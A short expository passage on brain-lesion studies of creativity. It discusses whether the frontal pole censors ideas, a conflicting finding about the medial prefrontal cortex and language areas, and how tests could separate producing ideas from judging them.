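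If the frontal pole holds ideas back, damage to it might release them. Kutsche and colleagues looked at earlier tests of 56 patients with damage to different parts of the brain. Patients with damage to the frontal pole did better than the others, and on one task better than healthy people. Those with damage to the side of the frontal lobe did worst. The researchers suggest that the frontal pole may help evaluate or censor ideas, but call this speculative.

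Other findings complicate this account. *The structure of creative cognition in the human brain* reports that damage to the right medial prefrontal cortex, near the frontal pole, severely reduced patients' originality, while damage to some language areas on the left was associated with higher originality. The review suggests that those language areas store conventional knowledge that competes with new ideas, so they would be a source of rival candidates rather than a critic.

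To show that producing ideas and judging them are separate parts of problem solving, researchers would need to find some patients who produce good ideas but can't tell them from bad ones, and others who judge ideas well but can't produce good ones. Creativity tests mostly score the ideas that people finally give. A patient with a low score may have had no good ideas, or may have had several and rejected them, so the tests would also have to ask patients to judge other people's ideas.
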